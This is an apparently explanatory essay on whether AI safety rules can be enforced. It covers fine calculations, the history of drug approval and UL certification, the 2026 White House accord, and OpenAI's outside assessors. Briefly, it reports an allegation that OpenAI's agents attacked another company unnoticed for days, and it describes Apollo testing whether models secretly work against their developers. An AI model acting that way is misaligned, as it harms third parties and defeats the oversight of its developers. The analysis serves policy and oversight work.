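| California's lawsuit | Allegation | Whether OpenAI broke the law or created a public nuisance |

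### When a fine is worth risking

A developer deciding whether to obey a rule can compare the likely fine with what it would gain by breaking the rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that skipping a required test would let it release a model a month earlier and make an extra €20 million in profit. If the fine is €15 million and the developer has a 10% chance of paying it, the expected fine is €1.5 million, and skipping the test gains €18.5 million on average. Better detection alone wouldn't change the developer's decision, because even a certain fine of €15 million is less than €20 million.

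The 10% could come from several steps. Perhaps the regulator has a 50% chance of noticing the missing test, a 40% chance of proving that the developer had to run it, and a 50% chance of imposing a fine instead of accepting a promise to do better. Multiplying these gives 10%. If legislators wrote the duty more clearly and the chance of proof rose to 80%, the overall chance would double to 20% without more inspectors. By contrast, rules like Local Law 144 make a breach hard to prove because they give the employer discretion.

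The calculation above also uses the wrong maximum for a large developer. The EU's limit on fines is 3% of worldwide turnover once that turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. A 10% chance of that fine has an expected cost of €60 million, three times what the developer gains from the early release. But the Commission could impose less, and EU law requires fines to be proportionate. If the developer expects a fine of €100 million, the expected cost falls to €10 million and skipping the test becomes profitable again.

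California caps fines at $1 million per violation, regardless of the company's size. A developer that stood to gain $20 million by breaking the rules would have to expect fines for more than 20 violations before complying became cheaper.

Companies also care about their reputation. A bank may stop buying from a developer that has broken a safety law, and a developer with a €20 billion annual turnover would lose €200 million a year if customers who bring in 1% of its sales left. The threat of losing customers deters violations only if customers find out about them. The Commission has kept most recipients of its requests anonymous, which is fair to companies that may have done nothing wrong but also protects any guilty ones from bad publicity.

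The threat of losing a market could be even larger. If the EU supplied a quarter of the same developer's sales, a three-month withdrawal would cost about €1.25 billion in revenue. Even a 2% chance of that means an expected loss of €25 million in sales, though not all of it would have been profit. The developer may doubt the threat, however, because European hospitals and companies would also lose the model and would complain to the Commission.

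Other omitted factors make breaking the rule more attractive. Customers who arrive during the extra month may stay for years, and a fine may come only after a long investigation and an appeal. The developer may also worry that if it doesn't skip the test, a competitor will.

The calculation is for a company that decides to break a rule, but a company may also break one without knowing it. If the account in California's complaint is right, OpenAI didn't notice for days that its agents were attacking another company. A possible fine can still encourage a developer to pay for better monitoring. But a duty to report incidents can discourage monitoring, because a developer that watches its agents closely will find more incidents to report than one that hardly looks.

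## How to keep a regime on course and how to check one

Fines and investigations keep a rule working only as long as legislators support it. Some safety regimes have kept that support long after most people forgot the accidents that led to them. In the United States, new medicines have needed government clearance since 1938, and private certification of electrical goods is older. Both began with weaker rules than they have now.

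### How American drug approval gained its power

In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But the agency normally had only 60 days to object, and if it did nothing, the company could sell the drug.

In September 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the FDA and who, as a student, had helped investigate the 1937 poisonings. She thought the safety evidence was too thin and kept telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe limb defects in babies whose mothers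 had taken it while pregnant. It harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where the company had given the drug to doctors to try on patients.

Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959, mainly over its prices. Other senators had weakened his bill by the time the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's story in July 1962, but Congress passed a stronger version that October. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and wait for FDA approval before selling it.

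The demand for proof that drugs work came from Kefauver's hearings, before the thalidomide disaster. The disaster led Congress to pass the requirement, even though thalidomide did work as a sedative. Having a bill ready helped, because public attention might have moved on while someone wrote one.

The regime then lasted partly because companies came to value approval. A company that had paid for trials could tell doctors that its drug worked, and competitors that hadn't done the same couldn't sell theirs. In 1984 Congress also protected drugs with a new active ingredient from generic copies for about five years after approval. The agency also had scientists who could read the data and find flaws in it.

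Congress didn't exempt older drugs, either. The FDA asked outside panels to review about 3,400 products that it had cleared between 1938 and 1962, and judged roughly 1,000 of them ineffective. The review took more than twenty years, and one manufacturer, Upjohn, fought in court to keep selling a combination antibiotic.

A regime's survival doesn't prove that it does more good than harm. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the new rules had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and he found little evidence that they had mainly kept out ineffective ones. Economists still dispute his estimate.

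### The laboratory that insurers paid for

In 1893 insurers worried that the electric lights at the Chicago World's Fair would start a fire, and a young engineer named William Henry Merrill went to inspect the wiring. The next year he used the insurers' money to open a testing laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). The insurers wanted strict tests because they had to pay for fire damage.

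Manufacturers later took over the cost through fees, which created the conflict of interest described in the section on auditors. But insurers, building inspectors and large shops could refuse goods without the UL mark, and they had reason to stop trusting it if certified goods kept catching fire. UL's inspectors also visit factories unannounced to check that the product on the line matches the sample the laboratory tested.

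Manufacturers could cheat even under this arrangement. In 1980 the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric, whose circuit breakers were in millions of American homes, disclosed that Federal Pacific had obtained UL listings by deception.

### What frontier AI lacks

The accidents of 2026 got a lot of attention, but the best known, the Hugging Face breach, caused no reported injuries, and a stolen database is much easier to forget than a photograph of a child harmed by thalidomide.

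The US Commerce Department's AI centre has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST, the institute that houses it. But the centre tests only by agreement and cannot keep a model off the market, whereas Kelsey could block a drug by finding its application incomplete. Passing the centre's tests also doesn't earn a developer anything comparable to drug approval, since competitors can sell untested models.

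Insurers are in a worse position than in Merrill's day, when there were enough electrical fires for them to learn from their own claims which wiring was dangerous. A deeper problem, raised in an essay in Common Dreams, is that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards. The essay concludes that only licensing, independent tests before deployment and a legal power to stop are adequate for catastrophic harm, but it would still make insurance and compensation funds conditions of a licence. That is reasonable, because most AI accidents will be smaller than a catastrophe, and a hospital that has lost its records can be compensated.

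### Early benefits for companies that comply

Legislators can try to create some of the missing conditions. An early benefit helps a regime survive until its main benefits arrive, as the break-even example showed. It also gives the companies that receive it a reason to defend the rule.

A safe harbour is legal protection for companies that meet a stated requirement. Since 2018, a company in Ohio that follows a recognised cybersecurity standard has been able to use that as a defence if someone sues it over a data breach. The law gives companies a reason to adopt a standard without fining those that don't, though there is little evidence on whether it has reduced breaches.

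As with Ball's plan for private certifiers, the danger is that a safe harbour also protects developers with weak certificates. Suppose a developer expects $200 million in legal claims, and any certificate would halve them. A strict certifier costs $40 million, including the repairs it would require, and a lenient one costs $5 million. Since either certificate saves $100 million, the developer is $35 million better off with the lenient one. If the lenient certificate cut the claims by only a tenth, it would save $20 million, and the developer would do better with the strict one. So the protection ought to depend on how deep the audit went, and a developer that hid something from its certifier should lose that protection. A state that can't yet tell strict certifiers from lenient ones shouldn't offer a safe harbour.

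Eligibility for government contracts is another possible benefit. The US government has required security authorisation for cloud services since 2011 through a programme called FedRAMP, and companies accept the cost because federal agencies are valuable customers. A company could game such a rule by getting a separate government edition certified and selling a less protected one to everyone else. Agencies may also weaken the rule, because an agency that already depends on a model will be reluctant to reject it. The Common Dreams essay adds that licensing must not let an administration "extract favors" such as unrestricted military access to models, and the same risk applies to contracts.

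An insurer could charge a developer less for passing a good audit and refuse to cover one that had no audit. But policies have limits. If a policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $20 billion accident as in a $500 million one, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. American nuclear plants address part of this problem with a pool: once an accident exhausts one operator's own insurance, the operators of all the other reactors have to contribute, up to a limit set by Congress. That gives each operator a reason to worry about the others' safety. A pool of AI developers might do the same, although developers would also have a reason to hide near misses that could raise their premiums.

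Of the three, purchasing seems the best place to start. A government can end or decline to renew a contract far more easily than it can take back legal immunity, and purchasing doesn't require anyone to give up the right to sue.

### Money, staff and a standard before the start date

Many EU countries have been late to set up regulators. Legislators can make such delays less likely by creating the office, its budget and the duty it will enforce in one law, and by providing the money at least a year before the duty applies. A fixed levy on developers would make the budget less dependent on each year's politics.

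The regime can be gamed by filling the office with people who lack the skills for the work. Twenty lawyers who can't read a test result would fill the posts, but they couldn't do Kelsey's job. The FDA's experience with fees is also a reason not to let companies bargain over the levy.

A regime also needs a fallback for when the official standard is late. The AI Act let the Commission write "common specifications" where standards were missing but didn't require it to, and the Commission proposed a delay instead. The US Congress set a tougher fallback for hazardous waste in 1984. It told the EPA to write treatment standards for hundreds of wastes by May 1990, and banned companies from dumping any waste on land if its standard wasn't ready by then. Chemical companies would otherwise have gained from delay, but this provision, known as the "hammer", meant that they needed the standards on time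 too. The EPA met the final deadline, though it then allowed extra time for some wastes because there weren't enough treatment plants.

Companies will try to delay the official standard if the fallback is weaker, but legislators would probably postpone a fallback as drastic as a ban on all frontier models. The fallback should therefore be somewhat stricter than the expected standard but possible to meet. Illinois, for example, could provide that if no accepted audit standard exists by January 2028, auditors must at least rerun a sample of the developer's tests and read its internal incident records.

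### Reviews that leave the rule in force

When a law schedules a review, the important detail is what happens if the review is late or legislators can't agree on it.

US security rules for about 3,200 high-risk chemical plants expired on 28 July 2023 because Congress hadn't renewed them. The House had voted 409 to 1 for an extension, but one senator's objection stopped the Senate from passing it quickly. Under the Clean Air Act, by contrast, the EPA has to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years, but each limit stays in force until the agency changes it. The agency has often finished its reviews late, and the old limits still applied in the meantime.

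A review that can't suspend a rule can still weaken it. Everyone who wants the rule loosened knows when to lobby, and the reviewers may depend on records that the companies chose to keep. Legislators can limit this by stating in the original law which evidence the review will use, such as missed incident reports or the results of repeated tests. Companies would then have to produce that evidence from the first year, before they knew whether it would support their case.

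### The White House accord and its dates

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a good case for checking a regime early, because its first dates fall within weeks. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its full title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the president's name for AI in general.

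The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length from the accord, which contains four commitments. Each company should have "robust internal controls" that monitor its models during training and deployment, cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and prevent the models from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should independently do the same. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

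The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

It had no dates until 3 December, when the signatories met the administration's AI task force. CNA reports that each company agreed that by 31 December it would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how it would put its controls in place. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by that day to review compliance.

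The order of these dates is a problem because companies must hire an auditor a month before the standards have to exist. A board committee could meet on 31 January to review compliance with standards that took effect that morning, before the auditor had tested anything. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, also notes that there is no date for finishing an audit. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 30 December for a short review of its paperwork.

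### Ten questions for checking a regime

The checklist below is based on the signs of stalling and gaming described in earlier sections. A reader can answer most of its questions from a rule's text, an agency's website and news reports. The last column applies the questions to the accord as it stood on 4 December 2026.

| Question | Warning sign | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Does every main duty have a date? | "In due course", or a date that has already moved | Met for first steps; no date for completing an audit |
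| Are the criteria due before the duties that rely on them? | A standard due after the deadline for compliance | Unmet: auditors come before the standards |
| Does a body with staff and legal powers check compliance? | Vacant posts, no budget, or no right to demand documents | Unmet: the task force discusses progress, but the accord gives it no powers |
| Does the rule cover the models and developers that matter? | Exemptions for internal models or for companies that opt out | Met for models in training; unmet for developers that haven't signed |
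| Could a stranger recognise a breach? | "Robust" or "appropriate", with no measure | Met for hiring an auditor; unmet for the controls |
| Does someone other than the company choose the auditor or repeat some of its work? | The company can replace a strict auditor | Unmet |
| Can the auditor test what it needs to, including the version in use? | The company picks the documents and the staff for interview | Not yet knowable: it depends on each contract |
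| Will outsiders see the findings? | A summary written by the company | Not yet knowable: the reports go to the board, and none of the four commitments requires publication |
| Does a breach cost more than it gains? | Small fines, or powers that nobody has used | Unmet: the accord has no penalties |
| If someone postpones or loosens a duty, does other protection remain? | A new date with nothing in the meantime | Not yet knowable: no deadline has passed |

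Adding up the answers would be misleading, because a regime's strength on one question can make up for its weakness on another. Drug companies pay for their own trials and choose the doctors who run them, so drug approval does badly on the question about auditors. It works anyway because FDA reviewers can examine the data and refuse approval. The accord has no comparable check, so its weakness on the choice of auditor matters more, as does its lack of penalties.

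The questions are worth asking again every six months or so. A regime with several gaps may be new and improving, but one with the same gaps a year later, or with dates that keep moving, is probably stalling. An answer of "not yet knowable" should include a date when someone can check again, which is 1 January for the contents of the audit contracts.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI is ahead of the December deadline. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November, announced agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as linking this work to its commitments under the accord.

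Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. Both projects are close to what the accord describes, since they test whether controls and detection work. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire's role is less like an auditor's, because it will help to debug models during training and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This may well make the models safer, but Goodfire can't independently judge models it has helped to fix.

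Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which employees they interview. It can withhold material from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses. Some restrictions are normal when outsiders handle trade secrets. Letting OpenAI choose the interviewees is harder to justify, because auditors most need to meet employees who have seen something go wrong.

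Time also limits what outside reviewers can check. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR employees and a researcher from another organisation had a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had much worse judgement than people. Apollo will now have four months.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to hire them. He thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord. But Sam Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge to embed evaluators with the same access as employees, and Mowshowitz concludes that the agreements don't meet that promise. OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not the earlier pledge. If other companies do the same, the accord could replace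 stronger promises with a weaker one.

### Flexibility and its critics

The libertarian Cato Institute makes the most detailed case for the accord. It argues that detailed rules written in advance can block useful products and go out of date, whereas companies can adjust voluntary controls as models change. Developers can choose a specialist auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and that auditor may find a flaw before anyone is hurt. After an accident, a court could use the audit records to tell bad luck from recklessness. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also defended the accord, calling it "a significant positive step".

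Speed is an advantage. If the companies keep to the dates, all six will have outside auditors three months after signing, a year before Illinois's audit duty begins. Cato's preference for letting developers choose their auditors is less convincing, given what happened in Gujarat when researchers assigned them instead.

Cato also argues that the accord has some force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might act against a company that broke a public promise. That could work for a specific promise, such as hiring an auditor by 31 December. It would be much harder for a promise of "robust" controls, because the FTC would first have to show what "robust" meant. A company's lawyers could also point out that it only promised to "aim" for a board meeting. And the FTC would have to choose to bring a case over an agreement that the president described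 as self-policing.

Cato also questions the accord because a new developer that never signed would have no duties under it, and smaller companies had no say in rules that may later bind them. The accord also doesn't specify what the government may do after a bad audit, or whether a good one protects a company from a sudden export ban like the one on Anthropic's models.

Critics of the accord focus on its wording. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist, noted that it does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or provide a way to measure them, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Law professor Kimberlee Weatherall said companies could define safety on their own terms and that the text contained no consequences for a breach.

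Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the accord with the agreements companies negotiate with CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investment for security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The writer, who worked on such agreements, complains that the accord says only that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt the controls, which nobody can prove false. This is slightly unfair, since the accord also says the companies "are committed to doing this". But changing "should" to "shall" wouldn't help much until someone had defined the controls and had the power to inspect them.

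The December dates partly answer this criticism, because anyone can check on 1 January whether six companies have named an auditor. Outsiders will learn little from the names alone, so it will matter more whether each company publishes the scope of the work, the length of the contract and the grounds on which it can withhold evidence. It would be a good sign if an auditor could publish its findings without the company's approval. If the minimum standards that follow a month later contain numbers, outsiders can compare the six companies and notice when one loosens a limit.

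The task force may make some of this easier to check. It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026), and Crowell & Moring reports that it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. If the 120 days run from the president's announcement on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February, the day after the accord's last deadline. The report could list what each company has done and which deadlines it missed, though the accord does not require this.
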